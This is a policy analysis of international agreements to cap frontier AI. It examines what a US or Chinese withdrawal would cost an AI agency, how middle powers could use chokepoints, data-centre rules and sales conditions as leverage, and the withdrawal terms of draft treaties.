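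Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects this kind of pressure to break agreements. He thinks a likely ground for withdrawal is that a state outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than its members. If no such state existed, he would leave out the withdrawal clause. He has in mind a country that never signed and has to acquire chips first. A leading state that had just left would be a more serious competitor because it would already have the chips and laboratories.

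Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, put numbers on a closely related choice. They study devices that could prove or restrict what an AI chip does, and they ask when two rival powers would keep an agreement based on them. Each power can comply or cheat. They give the agreement a value of 1 and winning an AI race a value of *V*. Losing the race and a catastrophe that harms both sides are each worth 0. If *p* is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe and *f* is the chance that the first to cheat would win it, complying is better when

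*V* × (1 − *p*) × *f* < 1.

Their example sets *V* at 1.5, which assumes that states value dominance somewhat more than their present position. It sets *p* at 0.1, partly because the median respondent in a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers gave at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie assume that an uncoordinated race would carry a higher risk than that overall estimate. With these values, cheating is worthwhile only if the first to cheat has more than a 74 percent chance of winning. The threshold is sensitive to *V* and drops to 56 percent if *V* is 2.

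An open exit differs from cheating because the other side learns of it immediately. Aarne and Petrie expect quick detection to keep the first mover's chance of winning close to 50 percent, which would make leaving first worth only 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.675. But those odds apply to evenly matched rivals. A state that starts well ahead has a better chance of winning, so in this model the United States has more reason than China to leave first.

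The model takes for granted that once one side defects, the other abandons the agreement too. Extending the payoffs shows when that would be rational. Suppose the rival has left, and the remaining state must decide whether to stay bound:

1. If it stays, there is a probability *q* that the rival's unrestricted work causes a catastrophe, worth 0.
2. If there is no catastrophe, there is a probability *d* that the rival gains a decisive lead. The remaining state has then lost, which is worth *L*. Otherwise the old balance survives, worth 1.
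3. If it leaves, both states race and the probability of catastrophe is *p*. If they avoid one, the remaining state wins with probability *w* and otherwise loses.

Staying is worth (1 − *q*) × [(1 − *d*) + *dL*], and leaving is worth (1 − *p*) × [*wV* + (1 − *w*)*L*].

With Aarne and Petrie's values for *V*, *p* and *L*, and assumed values of 0.4 for *w* and 0.05 for *q*, leaving is worth 0.54. The state should therefore stay if it puts the rival's chance of a decisive lead below about 43 percent. A more dangerous race makes staying more attractive. If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.2, leaving is worth 0.30, and the state should stay if it puts that chance below about 62 percent.

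If losing is worth nothing, a state that is sure to lose by staying can't end up worse off by racing. Aarne and Petrie concede that this assumption is unrealistic, because states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. Suppose instead that losing is worth 0.3, and that the chance of catastrophe is 70 percent in a two-way race and 20 percent with one unconstrained rival. Staying is then worth 0.24 even if the rival is certain to win, and leaving is worth about the same.

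The rival's chance of a decisive lead depends heavily on the starting gap. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. If the United States stayed under a cap after a Chinese exit, much of that lead could disappear within a year. With a two-year lead, the United States would have time to wait and see what China did outside the cap. That is one reason Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want to extend the American lead, which they say would buy time to manage risks. If the United States left instead, China would fall further behind by staying, but with far less compute it would also have a poor chance of winning a race. On this reasoning, the United States is more likely to follow China out than China is to follow the United States.

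The calculation also depends on whether governments believe that AI has a single winner. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes, and criticises, a common view in Washington that whoever first reaches roughly human-level general AI will use it to win the wider contest. If an early lead instead brought ordinary commercial and military advantages that others could later match, *d* would be small and a state would lose little by staying. Fear can still push governments towards leaving. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable.

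A notice period gives the second state an easy way to protect itself. Finke recommends four months, roughly the shortest time any developer has so far taken to build a frontier data centre. If both leading states had to give four months' notice, the second could announce its exit a day after the first and stay bound only one day longer. It could also revoke its notice if the first state changed its mind. A cautious government would probably announce at once, which would make a double exit more likely but leave four months to negotiate. Events could move fast after that because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, members of an agreement based only on verification keep large stocks of chips that they could immediately turn to forbidden work.

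If *r* is the probability that the United States follows China out, expected coverage by location after a Chinese exit is 90 − 72*r* percent. At even odds, coverage would be 54 percent, so the agency would expect to lose 46 percent of world compute, even though China holds only 10 percent. There is no existing AI agreement on which to test these probabilities, and the argument assumes that the agency's rules slow members' AI development. If the agency instead shared safety standards, American laboratories would be free to keep developing AI after China left, and the United States would have little reason to follow.

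### Laboratories, expertise and money

A leading state's membership also brings benefits that a count of its chips doesn't measure, most importantly access to its laboratories. Chesterman stresses that private firms decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. The agency can ask to see those decisions being made while the firms' home state is a member, but after the state leaves, the agency can test only the products that the firms release.

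An agency that had lost the United States would depend on Washington's goodwill for access to the models it most needed to examine, and might not get it. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and the company switched them off for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *AI has granted America vast new powers*. The newspaper expected the ban to be short-lived.

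Both states would take expertise with them. American researchers without foreign co-authors produce a significant majority of AI safety research, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). TIME reports that China produces far more top AI researchers than the United States. More than half of the researchers behind the DeepSeek-R1 model had never left China to study or work, so an agency could not count on finding such people abroad. The loss of expertise might still be smaller than the loss of laboratory access, since scientists could advise the agency after their government left, unless that government forbade it.

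Money would be hard to replace because frontier AI has become expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised well over $100 billion, and Hindustan Times' *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China* concludes that a state-backed attempt to catch up with American models would fail. It cites Quaero, a rival to Google that the French and German governments announced in 2005 and that few people now remember. The remaining members could not recreate the laboratories they had lost access to, though an AI agency would not need to build a frontier model. Governments have also not been generous towards new institutions. Chesterman, who worked for the UN's advisory body on AI, writes that when states discussed an AI architecture at a UN summit in 2024, they had no appetite for anything ambitious, and money was even scarcer.

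The agency might also stop being the body that others look to for rules. According to the same article, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks that if the United States regulates frontier models alone, the rest of the world will sign up to its system. The remaining members could then end up following rules from Washington that they did not help write.

### What an agency could do without much compute

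One objection is that an agency does more than restrict training. The Carnegie Endowment sorts the proposed tasks of AI governance into four groups: assessing the science, promoting norms and standards, sharing access to AI's benefits, and protecting collective security. Only security work, such as enforcing a cap, clearly requires the agency to cover most of the world's compute.

Scientific assessment already goes on with little American involvement. In summer 2026 the UN's scientific panel, which has 40 members from all five UN regions, presented its first report to governments. The United States took part only at working level, sending a White House adviser whose remarks emphasised adoption and economic growth, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A panel like this could continue after either state left an agency, but its evidence would be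 older because it would rely on published results. The panel warned that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Without information about unreleased models, clear evidence would come even later.

Standards can affect even a state that stays away. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that Chinese standards are gaining ground in developing countries while Washington stands aside, and that their spread would raise costs for American AI companies. They therefore urge the United States to take part.

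The same example shows how an exit could change the standards. If the United States left and China stayed, China would be by far the agency's strongest AI power. A Chinese government think tank has published an AI safety benchmark that includes "sensitive politics", with questions on territorial sovereignty and major national policies. Democracies in the agency would have to resist such tests without American help. They might succeed, since they would still have votes and large markets, but the agency could spend much of its time on that dispute.

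Incident reporting would survive in part. Finke notes that the AI Risk Repository, a public database that no treaty supports, counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. Remaining members could report fraud, cyberattacks and other harms on their own territory, wherever the developer was based. But they would seldom hear about failures inside an American laboratory. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) points out that the accord President Trump and leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 names no public authority to receive reports. Unless Congress or the states required such reports, an American exit could leave no public body with a full record of incidents.

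An agency could therefore still do useful work after either country left. But its remaining tasks would mostly inform governments and users, and none would stop a laboratory in the departed state from training a dangerous model.

### Rules on how people use AI

Another objection is that training compute is the wrong thing to count. People use AI in every country, so an agency that governed use would have something to govern wherever it had members. Anthropic says that 80 percent of its consumer use is outside the United States, according to The Straits Times. If its users were typical and every other state remained a member, the agency would still cover about 80 percent of governed activity after a US exit, compared with 28 percent if it counted chips by location. Anthropic's figure is weak evidence about the whole world, since it excludes business customers and every other developer. The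 general point still holds, because applications are far more widely spread than frontier training.

As under the ICAO model, the remaining members could still apply such rules to products sold on their territory. Rules on use would do much less about dangers that arise before a product is on sale or that come from the departed state's territory. Görgen recounts that in mid-2026, OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. If a developer's agents accessed a European ministry's website from servers in the United States after an American exit, a rule for products on sale in Europe might not apply to them.

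The departed state could also decide which models remained available for the agency to govern, as the June order against Anthropic's foreign users showed. A country that had built its hospitals or factories around an American model would hesitate to enforce a rule if doing so might lead Washington to withdraw the model. Models that anyone can download would weaken this threat, because a foreign government cannot switch them off once users have copies, but they would also be harder for the agency to control.

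Leicht himself partly accepts the case for this kind of agency. He wants most work on international AI governance to shift to improving how countries respond once powerful AI is in use. That would give the remaining members plenty to do, but they would be managing the effects of systems whose development they could no longer influence.

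## The case that allies and chokepoint states could make up for the loss

After an exit, the remaining members would still have things the departed state needs. They would host some of its companies' data centres and buy much of what those companies sell. Their own firms would make machines, memory and materials that the departed state could not soon get elsewhere. People who think these assets could make up for the loss want middle powers to pool them, because Washington or Beijing can pressure one small state more easily than ten acting together. Many of their proposals come from the second half of 2026, after the United States briefly cut the rest of the world off from two of its best AI models.

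### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic announced that it would extend access to Mythos, its most capable model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Less than two weeks later, on 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend all use by foreign nationals of Mythos 5 and of Fable 5, a version for the public with extra safeguards. According to Anthropic, the order included foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

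The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. In *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*, Gold (2026) reports that Amazon said it had found a way to give Fable the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor flaws, all already known, which other public models could also find. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Meanwhile, the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few approved partners, but it later dropped that restriction too.

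Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that the administration wanted to shut down a model for domestic reasons and used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice, not because it was trying to hurt its allies. But a government that is not thinking about its allies will not consider what they might withhold in return, so the allies would have to make any threat well known beforehand.

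The idea of pooling strengths predates the cut-off. Leicht had already advised middle powers to build their policy around bottlenecks between AI and its real-world effects, and the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* had proposed that the EU start a club to share the costs of frontier development. After June, supporters had a recent example of what they feared. guywj's *The Future's Not Set* summarises a coalition that the investor Judith Dada outlined in The Economist. The Netherlands would contribute ASML, South Korea its high-bandwidth memory, Japan its chip-making equipment, Canada and Norway energy, Germany industrial data, and Britain talent and security expertise. In return, these states would demand reliable access to American frontier models.

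A coalition of allies and chokepoint states could apply pressure in support of an AI agency by withholding supplies, regulating the data centres on its members' soil, or setting conditions on sales in their markets.

### Withholding supplies

The supply lever works through export licences. The Netherlands already uses them against China, which cannot buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines. Bond University puts the cost to the Netherlands at billions of dollars in lost sales. The Dutch acted in support of American policy, but the same method could support an agency's rules if the chokepoint states took four steps:

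1. They choose goods that the departed state cannot soon replace, such as lithography machines, Taiwanese fabrication and packaging, South Korean memory or the Japanese coatings that lithography needs.
2. Each state passes a law under which its firms need a licence to export those goods, directly or through another country.
3. They all attach the same condition to their licences. Whoever ends up with the chips must register them with the agency and admit inspectors to the data centres where they run.
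4. If a state leaves and its companies stop meeting the condition, the suppliers refuse further licences together, so that buyers cannot turn from one to another.

These goods are useful only in combination. The University of Navarra's *The 'Ramaggedon'* points out that the processors TSMC makes in Taiwan are useless for AI without South Korean memory, and ORF America's *Beyond ASML* makes a similar point about the Japanese coatings. A coalition might therefore be able to stop production of finished chips without every supplier's help. But a supplier that stayed out would still lose business, so it would have a reason to oppose the plan.

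The licence condition in step 3 might be more useful to an agency than a complete cut-off. Chips already in American data centres would keep running whatever the suppliers did, but they would soon be a minority. The world's capacity for 8-bit arithmetic recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, chips less than a year old would make up at least (2.6 − 1)/2.6, or about 62 percent, of the total at the end of the year. After two years, chips less than two years old would make up about 85 percent. So if the United States left, an agency could monitor much of America's compute again fairly quickly, provided American companies accepted the condition to keep buying chips. If they refused, the suppliers would have to decide whether to cut them off.

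The United States and its allies already withhold much of the chip technology they could deny China. Natalucci and Rebucci (2026) estimate that China is still likely 5 to 10 years from making its own EUV machines or advanced chip-design software. The present restrictions would therefore keep hurting China if it left the agency, but they could not serve as a new penalty. The coalition could threaten to withhold other goods, such as purified silicon. Liu (2026) reports in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that Germany and South Korea purify about 69 percent of China's silicon. China, the world's largest consumer of semiconductors, could retaliate by cutting its orders from foreign chipmakers.

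Suppliers also tend to weaken their leverage by using it. When Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up its own producers, as Liu recounts. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank in London, advises governments to keep such leverage within allied coalitions as a deterrent and not to use it routinely. For an AI agency, that could mean writing the licence condition into the founding treaty, so that any government thinking of leaving would know the consequences in advance. The threat might not be believable, however, and both guywj and Dylan, in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, conclude that ASML has given the Dutch little leverage on its own.

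### Rules for data centres on members' soil

A state can already regulate a data centre on its territory, whoever owns it. A data centre needs planning permission and a very large supply of electricity. The host state could grant both on condition that the owner registers its chips, reports large training runs and lets the agency's inspectors in. The owner would owe these duties under the host's own law, so they would continue after the United States or China left the agency.

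About 18 percent of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China, or at least 2.7 million of the more than 15 million H100-equivalents that existed at the start of 2026. This estimate is rough because it applies a share of recent deliveries to the entire stock. If China stayed after a US exit, its 10 percent share would add about 1.5 million by the same method. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, puts Europe's share at only 5 percent in October 2025.

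With 2.7 million H100-equivalents under inspection, an agency could check how companies run AI models in member states and detect large training runs by anyone renting chips there. It could also stop a laboratory from moving forbidden work between members, which matters a great deal for a compute cap. But it could not track work that an American company moved back to the United States, where most of its chips would already be.

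How firmly a host could enforce the rules depends partly on whether the data centre has been built. Before construction, the company can choose another country, so hosts compete for its investment. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, criticises a plan for Europe to offer American cloud companies permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks in exchange for access to frontier models. She expects it to deepen Europe's dependence. After construction, the company cannot move the building or its power connection, but it could still ship out the chips or cancel its next project. A host that wanted more investment would therefore be cautious about enforcement.

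Some hosts have also chosen to work closely with the United States. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes how the United Arab Emirates gave up hopes of full technological independence in exchange for privileged access to American models and became the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data centre programme. The Emirates would therefore have a lot to lose by enforcing an agency's rules against American companies after the United States had left.

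Hosting a data centre also gives a country control over the building but not over the company using it. The June order applied to Anthropic as a company, so Anthropic could not have kept Fable available to foreigners by running the model in a European data centre. Inspectors could still have checked the chips, but the host could not have forced Anthropic to break American law.

Hosting data centres might give members more power over Chinese companies than over American ones, because Chinese companies depend more on chips abroad and have far less compute at home to fall back on. If China left the agency and Malaysia stayed, Malaysia could require Chinese tenants to declare their training runs or lose access to its data centres. But the new American rule on foreign data centres may already force many of these tenants out, and their hosts could then no longer put pressure on them.

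### Conditions on sales

An agency's members could also regulate any company that sells in their markets. The European Union's AI Act already binds developers that put a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Article 2). A developer from outside the EU usually has to appoint a representative there for the authorities to deal with.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The Act allows training above this threshold, but the developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of crossing it or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

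These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict sales of the model or have the developer withdraw it from the market. Under Article 101, a developer that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models they were already selling before August 2025.

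American developers owe these duties because they sell in Europe, regardless of which treaties the United States has joined. An agency's members could pass similar laws and accept one set of tests, which the agency would run for all of them. The laws would not have to be identical. Liu favours "functional equivalence", in which countries use different rules that achieve the same security and accountability.

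A larger group would have more to bargain with. The combined economies of the EU and like-minded states such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea are larger than that of the United States, according to IEP@BU's *How the EU can Lead the Rest of the West*. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) attribute the EU's leverage in the contest over chips to both the size of its market and ASML. Losing such a market would matter to AI companies. Anthropic, for example, has most of its consumer users outside the United States.

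Conditions on sales can affect how American laboratories work at home, which hosting rules could not do. To sell a model in Europe, a developer must document how it trained and tested the model, even if it did all the work in Texas. But the Act generally leaves out models that a company uses only internally, so an agency relying on a similar law would learn nothing about those.

The strongest penalty is to ban the model, which also takes it away from users in member states. Neither a ban nor a fine would do much against Chinese developers that give their models away. A fine set as a percentage of turnover would be small because their turnover is small, and people who have downloaded a model can keep using it after the developer leaves the market.

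### When leverage is worth having

The study by Winter-Levy and colleagues helps show when members could bear the effects of such a ban. It sorts possible futures by how fast the best AI systems improve and by the "frontier premium", the gap between those systems and cheap or freely available alternatives. Each can be high or low, which gives four scenarios: Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

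In the Chokepoint World scenario, AI progress is fast and the gap between the leading developers and the rest is large. One or a few companies build systems that others cannot easily copy, partly because these companies have learned to prevent distillation. The United States keeps its lead in chips, and its security agencies press for limits on who may use the best models. Winter-Levy and colleagues think the best strategy for some middle powers would then be to hold a position in the supply chain that made Washington reluctant to cut them off. They consider such positions valuable in almost every scenario, but most valuable in those that threaten middle powers most.

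If American models were far better than free ones, members would find it painful to ban them, so their conditions on sales would be weaker. Their control over supplies would matter more, because keeping a lead based on compute requires a constant flow of new chips. If the gap were small, members could replace a banned model with a free one and enforce their rules more confidently. But many more developers could then build powerful systems, and the agency would have to monitor them all.

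Chatham House offers four options that depend more on what a country already has than on the future. A country can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share resources with other states, or hedge by mixing suppliers. A country that specialises should audit its strengths, concentrate on one or two, and block foreign takeovers of important firms. Chatham House regards Google's purchase of the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014 as a strategic loss for Britain. Countries that share should buy compute together, harmonise their rules and bargain collectively with AI companies. Sharing is the closest of the four to what the remaining members of an agency would need. States aligned with a superpower would probably follow it out of the agency, and states that hedge might not want to take sides.

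Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), in which "agency" means freedom to act, favours cooperation but opposes using chip supplies as a threat. It recommends "modular sovereignty", in which middle powers would pool work that needs scale, such as large training runs and testing, but each would control how it used the results. They would also make binding promises to buy from one another, giving their companies dependable customers. Brookings agrees that the United States relies on European, Japanese and South Korean suppliers, but says that using this as leverage would invite the confrontation that middle powers should avoid. It wants mutual dependence to encourage restraint on both sides.

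Even this milder plan could provoke Washington. Brookings expects the United States might attach conditions to chip licences, threaten tariffs or use its security ties to discourage members. It also cites a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led group for AI supply chains with 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. According to the draft, states cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. If the draft became policy, Washington could use the same words against an AI agency it had left, and some of the most important suppliers would have to choose between Pax Silica and the agency.

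Middle powers might also gain influence by auditing and certifying AI. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that technically able states such as South Korea, Singapore and India can do this when the United States and China cannot verify each other's AI capabilities or promises. Britain already has some of the necessary expertise. Its AI Security Institute has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*), and it helped test Fable's safeguards before release. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help advance cooperation among middle powers.

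Such agreements are with the companies, so they could outlast a government's exit from an agency, but only as long as that government allows them. According to Anthropic's description, the order of 12 June made no exception for foreign safety testers.

### A jointly built frontier model

Some more ambitious plans would have middle powers build their own frontier model. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training a model to writing a book, because the cost doesn't depend on how many people use the result. Countries can therefore share the cost of training and then run their own copies. The paper suggests a few core facilities in different countries, with Airbus and CERN, the European physics laboratory, as precedents. It also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count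 includes people from those countries who now work in California, and the project would have to persuade them to move.

The compute that the builders could use is much smaller than the 2.7 million H100-equivalents on their territory, since American companies own a large part of it. Their own largest projects are these:

| Project | Planned or installed chips | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter supercomputer, Germany | 24,000 | Running |
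| EU AI gigafactories | Over 100,000 each in an earlier plan for five | Tender for up to seven opened on 30 July |
| Noetra cluster, Japan | About 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips | Planned |

Jupiter or a gigafactory could train a respectable model. If Jupiter's chips match an H100 and run at half their peak rate, it could perform about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, more than 20 times the estimate for DeepSeek-R1. A gigafactory with 100,000 such chips could perform about 4 × 10^26 in the same time. But scientists already use Jupiter for other work, and no gigafactory is likely to be ready soon. The compute used in the largest training runs is growing about fourfold a year, so a model that would be competitive in 2026 could be far behind by the time its builders finished it.

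Staying at the frontier would therefore take much more money than one training run costs. According to guywj, Leicht puts the cost of a competitive laboratory outside the United States at $500 billion. The EU's gigafactory programme totals about €30 billion, including the private money the EU hopes to attract. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026 alone, much of it for AI.

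Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia could form the core of the project. He doubts that Britain, Japan and South Korea would reliably join, because they depend so much on the United States for security. He also expects Washington to offer individual members data centres or exemptions from export controls if they leave. To hold the group together, members might have to commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance. Leicht accepts that some readers will take his plan as proof that the project is impossible.

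guywj draws a different conclusion from the same difficulty. If a coalition must be able to resist American pressure in either case, it should first try pooling the leverage its members already have, which costs far less than a laboratory. If that worked, they would save the $500 billion. If it failed, they would at least have learned whether they could hold together before spending it.

A joint laboratory would restore some of what the agency lost when the United States left. The agency's inspectors could see how a large model develops from the first training run, and its staff could learn from people who build such systems. Members with a good model of their own could also enforce conditions on American models with less fear of losing access to them. But the agency would have access to only one frontier laboratory, and American laboratories would continue as before.

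The project would also need American chips. Noetra's planned cluster uses Nvidia processors, and Brookings points out that it therefore remains exposed to American export controls. If the agency's purpose was to enforce a compute cap, its members could not build a frontier model without exceeding the cap themselves. A joint laboratory makes sense for an agency that sets standards, but it would add a competitor to the race that an agency enforcing a cap was trying to stop.

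### From access to rules

Most of these plans are meant to secure access to American AI or independence from it. Using the same leverage to keep a state that has left an agency within its rules would probably be harder. American companies earn money by selling models to allies, so Washington often gives up little by granting access. But if it had left the agency to escape inspections or a cap, accepting those rules again would mean giving up what it had gained by leaving.

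The two aims could also conflict. If a coalition threatened to withhold memory chips until the United States readmitted inspectors, Washington might offer it guaranteed access to the best models in exchange for dropping the demand. Members that had joined mainly for access would be tempted to accept. The coalition would have to agree beforehand which aim came first, or Washington could satisfy the states that wanted access and leave the others without enough leverage to protect the rules.

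Limited demands on companies would be more likely to succeed than an attempt to bring the departed state back under every rule. The June episode is encouraging. By the time the controls ended, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on standards and future releases, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. Importing states could ask for similar commitments to an agency as a condition of sale. They would have less power over the company than its own government has, and they could not expect it to hand over information that Washington had forbidden it to share.

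## The case for building the agreement around the two leading states

People who want binding limits on frontier AI see a few company commitments as a poor substitute for a leading state's membership. They argue that no coalition can replace the United States or China, so an agreement has to serve both countries well enough that neither wants to leave. They say it should also make leaving slow, visible and unattractive.

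An agreement between the United States and China would rest on a shared interest in avoiding dangers that neither can manage alone. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on such dangers during the Cold War despite their rivalry. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs in the early 1960s for permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. The two states later worked together on nuclear verification methods, which helped them reach arms control agreements. The paper suggests that research on verifying AI commitments may suit rivals for similar reasons. But a limit on frontier AI would require much more of the United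 States and China than sharing a safety device required of the Cold War rivals.

### A treaty run by Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the most detailed plan, a draft, in November 2025. The institute is a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction. The draft puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. The Council sets policy, pays the regular budget and appoints the head of a technical body that does the daily work. The Council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the technical body's head can change the training limits alone, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

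Under the draft, the United States and China can verify compliance without trusting an international inspectorate. Each runs its own verification effort, using satellites and other intelligence, and the technical body must give both of them everything it learns. When a training run needs approval, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both give it in writing.

Members can also request a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site. The host must open the site within 24 hours, and each country must accept up to 20 challenge inspections a year. But the Council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. To catch each other cheating, the two would have to rely mainly on their own spies, their inspectors at declared sites, and whistleblowers, to whom the draft offers asylum.

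States with leverage have a smaller role. The Council can admit new members, and Scher and colleagues expect it to consider states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development. It can also invite others to join its debates without voting. Taiwan could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. The technical body would monitor chips starting with the manufacture of processors and memory, so it would need access to plants in Taiwan and South Korea from the beginning.

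Scher and colleagues want to limit how many governments must consent to a change, so that the agreement can adapt quickly. If every Council member must consent and each independently accepts 90 percent of proposals, 81 percent pass with two members but only 48 percent with seven.

States outside the agreement would find it very hard to obtain AI chips. The draft presumes that members will refuse to sell them chips or the equipment to make them. Outsiders could still rent chips in member states, under the technical body's monitoring, but Scher and colleagues say members could end these rentals too. A leading state that left would become an outsider, so the treaty would already provide for the supply cut-off that chokepoint states might otherwise have to organise after an exit.

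### What leaving would cost under the draft

The draft treaty has no end date, but a member may withdraw on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. During that year, it must show that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI after it leaves. It must move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and its advanced chip-making equipment out of its territory and into the Council's control, or permanently disable them.

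This would be very expensive for the United States, whose 72 percent share of world compute came to nearly 11 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026. Replacing them would cost over $300 billion at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues use, about $31,000 each. China would give up about a seventh as much. The clause therefore deters the United States more than China, but it also gives the United States more reason to refuse to sign.

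When a state lawfully leaves a treaty, the other members normally remain bound by their own limits and have no breach to respond to. This clause partly solves that problem, because a state that gave notice but kept its chips would break the treaty while still a member, and the others could then suspend their obligations. The weakness is enforcement. The draft lets any member take "protective actions" against a state that is building superintelligence, including one that has already left. These begin with sanctions and could escalate to sabotage or military strikes on AI hardware. The threat might work against a small country, but few governments would carry it out against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons.

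If the United States left a two-member Council, China would be the only member and could amend the treaty alone. The draft's articles on the Council and on withdrawal contain no rule for filling the empty seat. American allies would probably refuse to stay on those terms, and coverage by location would then fall towards China's 10 percent. The Council could prevent this by admitting several other states early, though this would slow its decisions. The same articles also do not suspend a departing member's veto during its notice year, so that member could block any Council response to its own exit.

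### A five-year term and four months' notice

In a July 2026 workshop paper, Finke puts more weight on a government's freedom to change its mind. He assumes that China and the NATO countries have agreed to cap training compute but cannot switch off one another's chips, so their main reason to comply is that a violation would damage their reputations. He argues that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little freedom.

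Under Finke's proposal, the agreement's first phase would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Before then, a state could withdraw only because of extraordinary events, and would have to give four months' notice.

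If the agreement has a fixed term, an unhappy government can wait for it to end instead of withdrawing, which gives the other members years of warning and avoids an open break. But Finke points out that AI companies confident that the agreement would end would spend its last years preparing to race, and that the renewal date would attract lobbying. A leading state could also reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension, ending the agreement for everybody without withdrawing. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could decide on renewal if unanimity seems unlikely. That would stop a small state from blocking renewal, but both leading states would surely insist on belonging to the group.

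Finke proposes a four-month notice period in case a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. Members should be free to train larger models by the time the data centre is finished. Finke assumes that the cap is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run, and four months is the fastest that a frontier data centre has been built so far. This notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

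The same reasoning works for other build times. Let *B* be the months the outsider needs to build, *D* the months before a member notices and gives notice, and *N* the notice period. If the member can resume training as soon as its obligations end, the outsider's head start is

*H* = *D* + *N* − *B*,

or zero if the result is negative. Finke's example has *D* = 0 and *B* = 4, so four months is the longest notice that gives the outsider no head start. He also mentions 12 months, the fastest planned schedule for a data centre that uses a gigawatt of power. The table compares both build times, with and without an invented two-month delay.

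| Build time | Delay before notice | Longest notice with no head start | Head start with 4 months' notice | Head start with 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | None | 4 months | None | 8 months |
| 4 months | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months | 10 months |
| 12 months | None | 12 months | None | None |
| 12 months | 2 months | 10 months | None | 2 months |

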